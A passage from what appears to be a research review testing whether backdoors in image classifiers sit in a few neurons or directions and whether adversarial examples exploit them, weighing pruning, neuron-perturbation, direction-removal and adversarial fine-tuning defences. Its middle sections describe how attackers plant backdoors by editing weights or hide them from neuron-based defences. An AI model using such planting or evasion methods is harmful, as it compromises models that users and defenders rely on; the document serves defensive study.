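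The all-to-all attacks are a better control because they have no single target label. Mu and colleagues found that ANP still lowered the ASR from 84–94% to below 2% for all five attacks, while Fine-Pruning left it at 66–93%. Removing neurons that merely represent one class could not explain ANP's result. ANP must have removed something required for the trigger to shift labels across all ten classes, while leaving most of what the network uses to recognise ordinary images.

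That is good evidence that part of the network serves the backdoor and isn't essential to the ordinary task. It is harder to say whether this part is small. *Fine-Pruning* reports that when Liu and colleagues pruned face, speech and traffic-sign networks, the attack stopped working only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons, yet clean accuracy was still close to its original level. So a small loss of accuracy doesn't imply that a method removed only a few neurons.

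The backdoor may have occupied fewer neurons than the 68% to 82% pruned before the attack failed. Some neurons may be nearly inactive on all images, with or without the trigger, and pruning by dormancy removes these first. The point at which the attack fails therefore shows where the backdoor neurons rank, not how many there are. If they had ranked as the most dormant, removing a few per cent would have been enough. One could estimate their number by restoring the pruned neurons in small groups and checking when the backdoor returns.

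A useful comparison would prune the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Fine-Pruning is a rough substitute, since it shows that removing many neurons doesn't automatically remove a backdoor. But a pruning result supports the localisation claim only if it includes the number of neurons removed as well as the accuracy before and after. Some backdoors may not occupy separate neurons at all. For example, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor that pruning could not isolate because the backdoor uses neurons the network also needs for clean images.

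### How well the methods recover high-TAC neurons

Iwahana and colleagues checked whether pruning methods find the neurons with the highest TAC. They ranked neurons in the penultimate layer by TAC and by each method's own score, then measured how much the top groups overlapped. The existing methods generally had low precision. The best, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), compares the network with a copy trained to unlearn the clean task. It found high-TAC neurons fairly well on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but poorly on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

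The overlap with TAC doesn't predict how well a method removes the backdoor. RNP left an average ASR of 62.65% on CIFAR-10, the worst of the five neuron-finding methods in the comparison. ANP left 49.34%, pruning by Lipschitz constant 29.33% and Fine-Pruning 19.57%. This is partly because the methods change the network by different amounts. RNP hardly affected clean accuracy (93.56%, compared with 93.73% before), so it may have ranked the right neurons highly but pruned too few of them. It could also be that high-TAC neurons in the penultimate layer mostly pass on a decision already made in earlier layers.

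FT-SAM, which doesn't look for backdoor neurons, did much better, leaving an average ASR of 2.02%. It fine-tunes the whole network towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Defenders thus don't need to locate a backdoor to remove it, so a successful defence is weak evidence that the backdoor was localised.

Iwahana and colleagues also propose a way to estimate TAC without the trigger, which bears directly on the hypothesis. They take the penultimate features hᵢ of a set of clean images and look for the smallest single vector s that moves all of them into class k:

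minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

w_k and w_j are the last layer's weight vectors for classes k and j. The constraint requires class k to score at least as high as every other class on every image, ignoring the last layer's bias terms. Only the worst image matters for each other class, so the problem has nine constraints on CIFAR-10, and standard software can solve it exactly.

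They solve this for every class and compare the lengths of the resulting vectors. For all six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the vector for the target class was by far the shortest. They convert each length to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of the ten lengths. The target class had z-scores between −2.35 and −2.92, while the z-score of the next shortest vector was never below −0.55. In a clean network, the lowest z-score was −1.48. With ten values, a z-score calculated this way cannot be below −3, so the target class in some networks stood out almost as much as possible.

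These results confirm part of the geometrical argument for the hypothesis, that after poisoning, the target class is unusually easy to reach from clean images in feature space. The z-scores don't measure how much easier, though, because if the other nine vectors are nearly equal in length, even a slightly shorter one gets an extreme score.

The shortest vector for the target class also correlates strongly with the TAC values of the neurons. So the cheapest way to push the features of clean images into the target class resembles what the trigger does to them. This is some of the best available support for the equivalence claim, but it has two weaknesses:

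- Class membership predicts some of the correlation, since both vectors move images into the same class. A useful control would be to correlate TAC with the average difference between the features of real aeroplanes and those of other images.
- The optimisation moves the features directly. An adversarial attack can change only the pixels, and the vector s may be one that no small change to the pixels can produce.

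A network can amplify a faint pattern, so an inconspicuous trigger can cause a large change in the features. Iwahana and colleagues justify their method by arguing that the change must be small. But Wang and colleagues' trigger raised the activation of the top neurons about sevenfold, and the stability Jin and colleagues observed suggests that triggered images lie far past the decision boundary. The trigger and the shortest vector may point in similar directions, but the trigger's effect is probably much larger than it needs to be to cross the boundary.

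### Attacking the neurons instead of the pixels

Wu and Wang based their pruning method on an experiment that is more relevant to the hypothesis than the pruning itself. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10: one benign, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. Both backdoors had class 0 as their target. Starting from random values, they then searched in 300 small steps for the changes p and q that most increased the loss on clean images. No image carried a trigger, and the search did not aim at any label.

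The backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one at every budget, and most of their wrong predictions were the target label. The benign network's errors tended towards another class, such as class 3. Optimising only to raise the loss was thus enough to find the backdoor.

Wu and Wang also tested whether class imbalance could explain this result. Relabelling 5% of the images from other classes leaves 7,250 training images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others, according to an appendix to *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They built a benign training set with the same imbalance by replacing the mislabelled images with real images of the target class. A network trained on this set assigned far fewer images to that class than the BadNets network did. They also tested the SIG attack, which leaves the classes balanced, and again most misclassified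 images received the target label. Mu and colleagues' experiments with untargeted pixel attacks would have benefited from a benign control with the same class imbalance.

According to Wu and Wang, backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, and rescaling their weights and constants activates them. This can work if, for example, a neuron's weighted input on a clean image is 2 and its constant is −2.5. The sum is −0.5, so a ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient back. With a budget of 0.3, the weighted input can rise to 2.6 and the constant to −1.75, which gives a positive sum of 0.85. If p and q start at random values within the budget, the neuron is already active in about 20% of cases, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow.

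Random starts are more useful here than in pixel attacks. Each neuron has its own p and q, so the chance of activating a given neuron doesn't shrink as the network grows. With ten independent neurons like this one, at least one would be active in about 89% of random starts. But if the weighted input and the constant are both negative, no budget below 1 can activate the neuron, so the explanation doesn't cover every dormant neuron.

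*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the effect to detect backdoored networks. It applies the same kind of neuron noise and checks whether the errors concentrate on one label. The results varied greatly from run to run, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the random starting point. This would be expected if the outcome depends on which dormant neurons happen to be active at the start.

To make detection more reliable, they add a mask m over the penultimate features g(x) and minimise

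L(g(x)·m) − L(g(x)·(1 − m)) + λ|m|

where L is the loss of the last layer on the masked features. The mask should keep the features that suffice for the correct label, and the penalty λ|m| keeps it small. Xu and colleagues then give the last layer only the remaining features, from the network with neuron noise. In their tests, this sharply lowered the accuracy of backdoored networks but not of benign ones. They report a detection success rate 9.99% higher on average than that of BTI-DBF, the best earlier method.

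According to *BAN*, noise on benign neurons leads to errors spread evenly over all classes, while noise on backdoor neurons leads to the target label. The claim about benign neurons doesn't quite fit what Wu and Wang found, since their benign network also favoured one class. Errors concentrated in one class are therefore not enough to identify a backdoor. The stronger evidence is that in the backdoored networks the favoured label was the planted one and the effect was much larger.

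These experiments support a version of the selection claim in which the adversary can alter the network's parameters, whereas the hypothesis lets the adversary alter only the image. The difference matters in two ways. First, rescaling a neuron acts on it directly, but a pixel change must reach it through all the earlier layers and changes many other neurons on the way. Second, Wu and Wang choose one set of changes for all the clean images, while an untargeted attack like that of Mu and colleagues finds a separate perturbation for each image, and another class may be easier to reach than the backdoor's target.

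Neuron perturbation shows that activating the sensitive neurons even slightly tends to make the network produce the target label. These experiments don't test the first half of the supposed route, from a small pixel change to those neurons. Abad and colleagues found no clustering, which could mean that the first half is missing in some networks. Running the neuron attack on their network would help to find out. If it led to the target label while PGD on the pixels still led away from it, the two forms of selection would clearly be separate.

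### Activation measurements and a circular choice of neurons

In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured the activity of individual neurons in twelve ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, eleven with backdoors from different attacks and one clean. They used Shap, a tool that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output, to pick the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most on triggered images. They then compared these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In all the backdoored networks, the activations were much higher with the trigger.

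The neurons' strong response to triggered images is close to circular as evidence for backdoor neurons, because Cheng and colleagues chose them because they drive the output on those images. Almost any network that labels triggered and clean images differently would have some such neurons. Their procedure would pick out the top 1% even if the backdoor were spread evenly over the layer.

The clean network is only a partial control. Cheng and colleagues stamped the BadNets patch on its input images and found no difference in activation. But the patch doesn't change the label a clean network assigns, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a backdoor from the effect of a changed label. A better control would be to select the neurons most important for real aeroplanes and compare their activation on aeroplanes and on other images. If the difference were as large as in the backdoored network,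 the measurement would be weak evidence about backdoors in particular.

UNIT avoids having to choose neurons by giving every neuron k an upper limit σ_k and replacing the activation f_k(x) with the smaller of f_k(x) and σ_k. An optimiser lowers the limits as far as it can without reducing accuracy on clean images by more than the defender allows. Cheng and colleagues report that this worked better than seven other defences across 14 attacks. This result suggests that triggers push some activations above the range needed to classify clean images. It does not show that only a few neurons are involved, since the limits apply to all of them.

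Cheng and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to test the selection claim directly. They could have passed a third set of images, made by untargeted attacks without a trigger, through the same networks. It would be evidence for selection if the attacks raised the activations of the chosen neurons more than those of other neurons in the layer, even for images that did not receive the target label. To avoid the circularity, they would also have to choose the neurons using one set of images and measure their activations on another.

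### Silencing the neurons and attacking again

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to attack a backdoored network, silence its backdoor neurons and attack it again. If those neurons draw attacks towards the target label, the wrong labels should no longer concentrate there after the neurons are silenced. No published study appears to have done this. Mu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on backdoored networks and also pruned such networks with ANP, but for the pruned networks they report only clean accuracy and ASR, not which wrong labels a new attack produces.

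The experiment would take little compute. With 10,000 images, the sampling error on a share of 40% is about half a percentage point, so even a modest decline would be visible in a single network. The share probably varies more than that between networks, so the experiment should cover several networks trained from different random starting points.

The choice of neurons would matter more than the number of images. ANP is poorly suited because it removes neurons that an adversary can exploit to raise the loss. If attacks then stopped favouring the target label, that could be because ANP removes the neurons that attacks can exploit, whether or not those neurons respond to the trigger. An experimenter who planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can rank neurons by TAC instead, preferably in a middle layer, where TAC is less likely to reflect the target class in general. Two control networks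 would be useful. One would have the same number of neurons silenced at random, and the other would have neurons silenced that are active on real images of the target class but barely react to the trigger.

If the concentration disappeared only in the network without its high-TAC neurons, the selection claim would have strong support. If the concentration remained at 40% after the ASR had fallen to zero, the backdoor neurons could not be causing it, and some wider effect of poisoning would be the better explanation.

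The experimenter can also test the equivalence claim by running the adversarial images made on the intact network through the pruned one and checking whether they return to their correct labels along with the triggered images. This test needs random pruning as a control, because Jin and colleagues found that even slight noise in the weights changes the labels of most C&W adversarial examples. Many might therefore return to their correct labels whichever neurons the experimenter removed. If the equivalence claim is right, removing high-TAC neurons should restore clearly more of these images than removing the same number of neurons at random.

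## Backdoors that are not confined to a few neurons

Several research groups have described backdoors that neuron-based methods fail to isolate. These backdoors seriously weaken the localisation claim if ordinary poisoning produces them, but the claim could still hold for ordinary poisoned networks if they appear only when an attacker deliberately hides or spreads the backdoor.

### Clean-label poisoning in spiking networks

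The backdoor in *Temporal Poisoning* comes from training on poisoned data, with no special effort to hide it from pruning. But the networks are unusual. They are spiking networks, whose neurons add up their input over time in a "membrane potential" and send out a pulse, or spike, when it crosses a threshold. Their input comes from event cameras, which record the time and place of each change in brightness. The trigger changes only the timing, for example by squeezing a whole recording into one of its 16 time steps.

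The researchers tested pruning on three datasets with two architectures each. As in the first stage of Fine-Pruning, they removed neurons from the last spiking layer before the output, starting with those that fired least on clean recordings, until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. In three of the six combinations, the attack success rate did not change. In the others, it fell by averages of 12, 25 and 28 points over three training runs, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points, so these declines may be mostly noise.

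*Temporal Poisoning* attributes this to the clean labels. Because the poisoned recordings belong to the target class, the network supposedly learns the trigger with neurons that also process normal recordings, which leaves no dormant neurons to prune. The study did not test this explanation. It neither measured which neurons respond to the trigger nor pruned a network with a relabelled backdoor for comparison.

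Earlier results suggest that the dormancy criterion is a more likely cause of the failure than the clean labels. SIG is also a clean-label attack, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered its success rate to below 2% in ordinary image classifiers. Pruning dormant neurons also failed on several attacks that do change labels.

The order of training may also help explain why the backdoors were not confined to a few neurons. The researchers trained each network on clean data for 5 to 54 epochs and added poisoned data only for the last 10 or 12. By then, most neurons were probably used for the ordinary task, so the backdoor had to share them. The test also covered only one layer and left out the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning.

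It may be possible to remove a backdoor from a spiking network. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) limited the strength of the signals passing between early convolutional layers, which lowered the average success rate of a relabelling attack from 100% to 8.44%. Because the limits applied to whole layers, the result does not show that only a few neurons carried the backdoor.

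Li and colleagues also found that a backdoor can affect a neuron without making it fire more often, which is a reason to distrust rankings by firing rate. On clean recordings, the output neurons of a backdoored network fired about as often as those of a benign one, but the membrane potential for the target class was clearly higher. This example covers output neurons and a single type of trigger, so it may not apply to the layer pruned in *Temporal Poisoning*.

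### Backdoors designed to evade neuron-based defences

An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing a trained network's weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Their backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about 3 points.

Although these backdoors are hidden from pruning, in the fully connected layers they use only a chosen 3–10% of the neurons, so they fit the localisation claim well. Fine-Pruning first removes channels with low activity on clean images. Hong and colleagues had avoided those channels, so they expected the backdoors to survive.

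This precaution didn't consistently make handcrafted backdoors more resistant to Fine-Pruning than poisoned ones. After Fine-Pruning had reduced clean accuracy by 5%, handcrafted backdoors in networks that read house numbers still had success rates of 89–96%, compared with 69–80% for poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 81–90% for handcrafted backdoors and 93–98% for poisoned ones, so ordinary poisoning evidently didn't put the backdoor in dormant channels there either.

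Hong and colleagues also report that their networks show no misclassification bias, a possible side effect of poisoning. If that were also true under untargeted adversarial attacks, a backdoor could sit in a small set of neurons without drawing attacks to its target label. The clustering in poisoned networks would then have to come from some other effect of poisoning.

An attacker who controls training can instead penalise differences between the network's internal activations on triggered and clean inputs. These activations cannot match completely, because if the network labels a frog image "aeroplane" only when the trigger is present, the penultimate-layer features must differ between the two versions of the image. The triggered image can still have the same features as a real aeroplane image.

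If training achieved this, several neuron-based methods would lose their signal in the penalised layer. The neurons that respond to the trigger would also be active on clean aeroplanes, so they would not look dormant, and their activations on triggered images would not form a separate peak. Pruning them would make the network worse at recognising aeroplanes. Trigger-activated change would still be large, but it would pick out neurons that represent aeroplanes in general.

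Such a backdoor could still depend on only a handful of neurons, because the network has to detect the patch in some earlier layer and a few neurons there could do it. But the equivalence claim would be very hard to test in the penalised layer, because an adversarial example that resembled triggered images there would resemble real aeroplanes just as closely.

### What the cryptographic results prove

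*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with access to all the weights and the training data. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, set out what the proof covers. For ReLU networks, it applies to classifiers with two classes and a single hidden layer, whose weights are random instead of learned. In an honest network, each hidden neuron's weight vector comes from the normal distribution N(0, I), which varies equally in all directions. In a backdoored network it comes from

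N(0, I + θννᵀ)

where ν is a secret vector with mostly zero entries and θ > 0 sets how much extra the weights vary along it. An attacker who knows ν can add a multiple of it to an input and shift the hidden activations enough to change the label.

The theorem is that, for suitable parameters, no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart much better than by guessing. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis, here the task of detecting a sparse direction of unusually high variance in random data, is hard. That assumption follows from a conjecture that hidden groups of fully connected points are hard to find in random graphs. An efficient algorithm's advantage over guessing goes to zero as the problem grows, but not necessarily as fast as cryptographers usually require.

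For this kind of network, the theorem is a counterexample to the localisation claim. The extra variance affects the weights of every hidden neuron, so no small set of them carries the backdoor. The theorem also limits the selection claim, because running PGD and looking at the results is an efficient test. If attacks on backdoored networks came out noticeably different from attacks on honest ones, that test would reveal the backdoor. But the proof depends on random hidden weights, so it does not establish what ordinary poisoning does to a trained network.

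Attempts to extend the guarantee of undetectability to trained networks have so far weakened it. According to Eggen and colleagues, a 2026 proof by Choudhary and colleagues for pre-trained image classifiers shows that the backdoor is undetectable only relative to a copy of the original network with random noise added. Normal training would not produce that noisy copy.

Eggen and colleagues work with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that their backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 proof doesn't carry over because the distribution of trained weights is unknown and the secret direction in their backdoor isn't random. They derive that direction from the boundary between two classes, so a tester could estimate it. Their conjecture also assumes that the tester has no benign version of the network and can't train one.

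Their pruning experiments had mixed results. Pruning stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 5%, and the triggers' success rates were then between 44% and 100% across 16 combinations of network and class pair. But the triggers are optimised perturbations that also fool the benign networks in up to 96% of cases, so the benign network's rate is a better baseline than zero. For one pair of blood-cell types, the trigger worked on 25% of images in the benign transformer, 98% in the backdoored one and 44% after pruning, so pruning removed about three quarters of the gain from the backdoor. For the trigger that makes the ResNet-18 classify ships as trucks, the rates were 33%, 93% and 93%, so pruning removed none of the gain.

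These triggers resemble adversarial perturbations by design. Eggen and colleagues start from a direction the network already uses to separate two classes, and strengthen it. The network's existing weaknesses therefore determine where the backdoor goes, which is the reverse of the original hypothesis.

### Directions instead of neurons

Karayalçin and colleagues point out that searching for backdoor neurons makes less sense in transformers, because the features of these networks don't necessarily correspond to single neurons. A feature can instead be a direction in activation space, given by a vector u of length 1. The feature's value is then the weighted sum u₁h₁ + … + uₙhₙ of the activations.

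Suppose a layer has 400 neurons, with each activation measured from its average on clean images, and the activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger raises half of them by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2. A single neuron is of little use for detecting the trigger, since even the best threshold on its activation would correctly classify images as clean or triggered only 54% of the time.

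Now let u be 1/20 for the neurons that rise and −1/20 for those that fall. On clean images the weighted sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The trigger raises it by 400 × 0.2/20 = 4. If the network gives the target label whenever the sum exceeds 2, the backdoor works on 97.7% of triggered images and misfires on 2.3% of clean ones.

Pruning would barely affect this backdoor at first. Silencing any 40 neurons lowers the success rate only to about 95%, and silencing 200 lowers it to 50%. Removing the single direction u cancels the trigger's effect completely and leaves the other 399 dimensions of the layer unchanged.

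Karayalçin and colleagues performed this kind of removal on vision transformers with planted backdoors. They took the backdoor direction r, scaled to length 1, from the layer where it had the clearest effect. They then edited every weight matrix W that writes to the network's shared activation vector:

W_new = W − r rᵀW

After this edit, none of these matrices can add anything along r. Across 33 networks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the Blend attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, still worked.

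Removing r might stop the network from ever predicting the target class. On CIFAR-10, that would lower clean accuracy by nearly 10 points, but the average drop was 1.5, so it cannot explain most of those results. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, however, it would lower accuracy by only about 0.8 and 0.35 points, which is close to the measured drops of 0.6 and 0.3. The accuracy figures therefore support a separate backdoor direction on CIFAR-10 but can't confirm one on the larger datasets.

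The localisation claim holds fairly well in vision transformers if it refers to a direction instead of neurons. This is a weaker claim, because a backdoor direction may involve a handful of neurons or all of them, and removing it works either way. For a direction given by a unit vector u, one could measure how many neurons are involved with 1/(u₁⁴ + … + uₙ⁴), which is 1 if only one neuron contributes and n if all n neurons contribute equally.

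A result from *Temporal Poisoning* suggests that a direction in feature space may reveal a backdoor that pruning fails to remove. Spectral Signatures, an older detection method, finds the direction along which the features of one class vary most and scores each example by its position along it. In the convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, pruning left the backdoor intact, but this score separated poisoned from clean recordings perfectly. Both groups belonged to the target class, so a difference in class cannot explain the separation. However, the altered timing of the poisoned recordings might have made their features unusual even in a benign network, and the method worked reliably in only two of the six combinations.

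### Whether attacks follow the backdoor direction

A backdoor spread across hundreds of partly active neurons should make the selection claim more plausible in one respect, because each neuron can contribute a little to the gradient that PGD follows, unlike a single dormant neuron. The evidence for this is mixed.

Karayalçin and colleagues ran five steps of untargeted PGD on clean images, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. On CIFAR-100, an even spread would give each wrong label about 1% of the images. The backdoor's target label received 0.2% with Blend, 0.6–0.8% with Trojan and 1.9–4.1% with WaNet. It reached around 5% with BadNets, but some other classes received similar shares. The target label stood out clearly only with BPP, an attack that slightly coarsens the image's colours.

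On CIFAR-10, Karayalçin and colleagues report results closer to the clustering that Niu and colleagues described. This is useful independent support because they used publicly available backdoored networks that they had not trained themselves. They suggest that the clustering is largely limited to datasets with few classes, although Mu and colleagues also reported it for 43 classes of traffic signs.

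Abad and colleagues may have found no clustering on CIFAR-10 partly because of how they trained their networks. Their WaNet backdoor worked on only 60.29% of triggered images, and just 1.03% of untargeted attacks on that network reached the target label. But their BadNets backdoor worked on 97.30%, and attacks did not favour its target label either, so a poorly learned backdoor cannot be the whole explanation.

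Karayalçin and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the change each attack caused inside the transformer. For WaNet and BPP, adversarial examples that reached the target label followed the backdoor direction more closely than the others, starting in the middle layers. For BadNets, the similarity rose only in the final layers, where the shared label could account for it. Their explanation is that PGD can imitate a faint trigger within its perturbation budget but not a conspicuous patch.

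This supports the selection claim for some faint triggers. The BadNets result suggests that a shared label doesn't produce similarity in the middle layers, but BadNets is an imperfect control. Patch triggers tend to reach the classification token later than faint ones, so in the middle layers of a BadNets network that token may carry little backdoor activity for adversarial examples to resemble.

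The equivalence claim remains largely untested in this form. When Karayalçin and colleagues attacked triggered images, the attack moved the activations strongly against the backdoor direction in the later layers, even when the image did not return to its original class. They infer that PGD has to reverse the backdoor feature. But in layers so close to the output, any attack that moves an image out of the target class would probably have a similar effect. A better test would repeat the silencing experiment proposed for high-TAC neurons, but remove the backdoor direction instead and use a random direction as the control.

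Abad and colleagues looked for "alternative triggers", perturbations that look different from the original trigger but push the features in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, they first repaired their networks with the defence from *BAN*, which reduced the original trigger's success rate to 8–21%. An attack guided by the backdoor direction still reached the target label for 74–87% of images. They conclude that the defence had removed the trigger but not the backdoor. But their attack could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels, and a targeted attack allowed changes that large would probably succeed on most benign networks too. Without a comparison with benign networks, the high success rate does not show that the backdoor survived.

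## Retraining on adversarial examples as a test of the link

If the adversarial examples of a backdoored network act like triggered images, a defender can use them to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The defender makes adversarial examples from photographs of frogs, trucks and ships, then continues training the network on them with their correct labels. Mu and colleagues argue that this works like training on triggered images with many different labels, which should stop the network from associating the trigger with the target label. Their defence and its successor, by Niu and colleagues, rely on this argument, so their results help test whether adversarial examples act like triggered images. The test is indirect because retraining can also remove a backdoor for other reasons.

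### Why retraining could break the tie

The mechanism is easiest to follow in the last layer. For an image with penultimate features h and correct label y, one step of training with the cross-entropy loss changes the weight vector of class c by

η(1 − p_c)·h if c = y, and −η·p_c·h otherwise

where η is the learning rate and p_c is the probability that the network gives class c. Suppose the adversarial version of a frog raises a backdoor neuron's activation to 5 and gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the weight from that neuron to "aeroplane" by 0.03. On a clean frog, the activation and the probability of "aeroplane" are both close to zero, so the weight hardly changes. After enough steps on adversarial frogs, the trigger may still activate the neuron but will no longer raise the aeroplane score much.

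The same steps also weaken neurons that recognise real aeroplanes, if the attack activates them. Training on clean photographs of aeroplanes repairs this damage, but it does not restore the weight from a neuron that stays inactive on those photographs. Training on adversarial examples and then on clean images can therefore remove the backdoor and keep most of the accuracy. This requires adversarial examples to activate the neurons that the trigger uses, but they do not have to activate those neurons more than others, so even a clear success would not establish the selection claim.

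### Adversarial fine-tuning

The simplest version of the defence, adversarial fine-tuning, assumes the defender has some clean images. Mu and colleagues used 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender runs an untargeted attack on each image, fine-tunes the network on the adversarial examples with their correct labels, and then fine-tunes it again on the original images to recover clean accuracy. The table compares this with plain fine-tuning on clean images.

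| Attack | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, adversarial fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 6.53% | 1.09% | 94.67% | 85.82% | 94.20% |
| Blend | 100.00% | 11.31% | 0.93% | 94.63% | 87.53% | 93.98% |
| SIG | 98.96% | 4.14% | 1.39% | 94.81% | 87.34% | 93.35% |
| Input-aware | 99.24% | 8.77% | 1.12% | 94.65% | 94.00% | 93.01% |
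| WaNet | 99.50% | 12.80% | 0.46% | 94.15% | 93.42% | 94.32% |

Adversarial fine-tuning nearly eliminates all five backdoors, but on CIFAR-10 plain fine-tuning already achieves most of that reduction. The adversarial examples account for at most the last 5 points of the drop in attack success rate (ASR) for BadNets and the last 12 for WaNet. Their contribution is much clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 99.26% for BadNets and 77.45% for WaNet, compared with 1.65% and 5.32% for adversarial fine-tuning. Blend was an exception there, since plain fine-tuning did slightly better (1.02% against 1.19%).

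The two methods probably did not use the same training settings. Adversarial fine-tuning ends with a round of plain fine-tuning on the same clean images, yet for BadNets on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.47 points, while plain fine-tuning alone lowered it by 8.85. The adversarial round is unlikely to have prevented the larger drop, because Niu and colleagues report that this round lowers accuracy. A difference in learning rate or number of epochs would explain the gap in accuracy and could also explain part of the gap in ASR.

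### What the improvement proves

Adversarial fine-tuning could work better simply because it changes the weights more. The network already classifies most clean images correctly and confidently, so their gradients are small and plain fine-tuning barely changes the weights. Adversarial examples fool the network, so their gradients are large. Nothing in the defender's data reinforces the backdoor, so a large enough change to the weights may destroy it wherever it is in the network. If so, fine-tuning on any images with a high loss might also work.

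In the comparison by Iwahana and colleagues, FT-SAM worked about as well as adversarial fine-tuning. This result supports this alternative, because FT-SAM fine-tunes the network without adversarial images and so does not use any resemblance between them and triggered images.

An obvious control is to fine-tune the backdoored network on perturbations made for a benign network, or on random noise of equal size. Neither paper reports this control in its main text. Mu and colleagues already had suitable images, because they had attacked a benign network to compare its adversarial examples with the triggered images.

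Both versions of the control have a weakness. Random noise of that size rarely fools a network, so it would produce small gradients and leave the weights almost unchanged. Perturbations made for a benign network might fool the backdoored one only some of the time, or might fool it through the backdoor. A better control would use targeted attacks on the backdoored network, each aimed at a wrong label other than the target label. These would fool the network as often as untargeted attacks and produce gradients of similar size. If retraining on them removed the backdoor equally well, the defence would not depend on the tendency of attacks to reach the target label.

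To interpret any of these comparisons, we would also need to know how far each procedure moved the weights and how much it reduced clean accuracy. The perturbation settings should be the same for every backdoor. Mu and colleagues tuned them to the attack, but a defender cannot do this without knowing the attack.

### Working from poisoned data

A defender may have no images that are certain to be clean. Progressive Backdoor Erasing, the full method of Mu and colleagues, starts from a random sample of the poisoned training set and repeats three steps:

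1. Attack the current network on the sampled images and fine-tune it on the adversarial examples.
2. Fine-tune it on the sampled images without perturbations.
3. Run every training image through the original and the repaired network, and keep the images whose class scores have changed least as the next sample.

The last step works because a repaired network should classify a triggered frog as "frog" instead of "aeroplane" but classify clean images as before. The defender measures the cosine similarity between each image's class scores before and after the repair, and keeps the 10% or 20% of images with the highest similarity in early rounds and about 70% later. On CIFAR-10 the method left an attack success rate of 0.86% for WaNet but 11.30% for BadNets. Mu and colleagues attribute the BadNets result to poisoned images that were kept by mistake, because a few of them are enough to plant a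 patch backdoor.

Progressive Unified Defense, from Niu and colleagues, adds several safeguards and needs only a small extra dataset, which may contain poisoned images. They sampled 10% of the training data for this purpose. An outlier detector called SPECTRE removes suspicious images at the start and again in each round. The defender also maintains a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the repaired networks so far:

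new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · current network

with α = 0.99 at first and 0.999 later. During the adversarial round, an extra loss keeps the current network's outputs close to the teacher's. At the end of each round, the defender takes the images identified as poisoned and trains the network to make their loss higher, with a penalty on changes to important weights. This is called unlearning. With a clean extra dataset, the defender skips all these additions and the method reduces to adversarial fine-tuning.

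Without clean data, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 0.31% and 1.44% for the five attacks, and clean accuracy was between 92.01% and 94.07%. These results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than those of adversarial fine-tuning, because the unlearning step uses real triggered images and so acts directly on the link between trigger and label. In an ablation on Blend, Progressive Backdoor Erasing left an ASR of 1.15%. Adding the teacher lowered this to 0.84%, adding SPECTRE to 1.02% and adding unlearning to 0.48%. Every version included adversarial examples, so the ablation doesn't measure what they contribute.

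Progressive Backdoor Erasing raised the network's accuracy on adversarial examples from 0.24% to 50.64%, which suggests another possible reason for the low attack success rate. A network that has become less sensitive to small perturbations in general may also stop reacting to a faint trigger such as Blend, even if the trigger and the perturbations act on different neurons.

### Shared adversarial examples

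Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, narrowed down which adversarial examples a repair has to deal with. They compare the original backdoored network with the network under repair, which starts as a copy of it. Any adversarial example that fools the network under repair falls into one of three groups:

- Both networks give it the same wrong label. Wei and colleagues call this a shared adversarial example.
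- The backdoored network still classifies it correctly.
- The two networks give it different wrong labels.

If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired network gives the target label to the same triggered images as the backdoored network did. Each of these images is therefore a shared adversarial example, provided that the trigger's change to it is within the attacker's budget.

This leads to a bound. Let R_bd be the backdoor risk, the share of images from other classes that the network under repair gives the target label when the trigger is present. Let R_adv be the share of these images for which some allowed perturbation fools that network. R_sub is defined like R_adv but counts only shared adversarial examples, except on images where the trigger never worked, for which it counts all of them. Then

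R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

If a defender reduces R_sub to 5%, the backdoor risk is at most 5%, even if other adversarial examples still fool the network. In this sense, only some adversarial examples are linked to the backdoor.

The converse doesn't follow. R_sub could be 60% while R_bd is 3%, because the repaired network also inherits ordinary weaknesses from the backdoored one. When the repair begins, the networks are identical and share every adversarial example, so R_sub equals R_adv. The bound also holds whatever perturbations an attack finds, even if PGD never produces anything resembling the trigger, so it is not evidence for the selection or equivalence claim.

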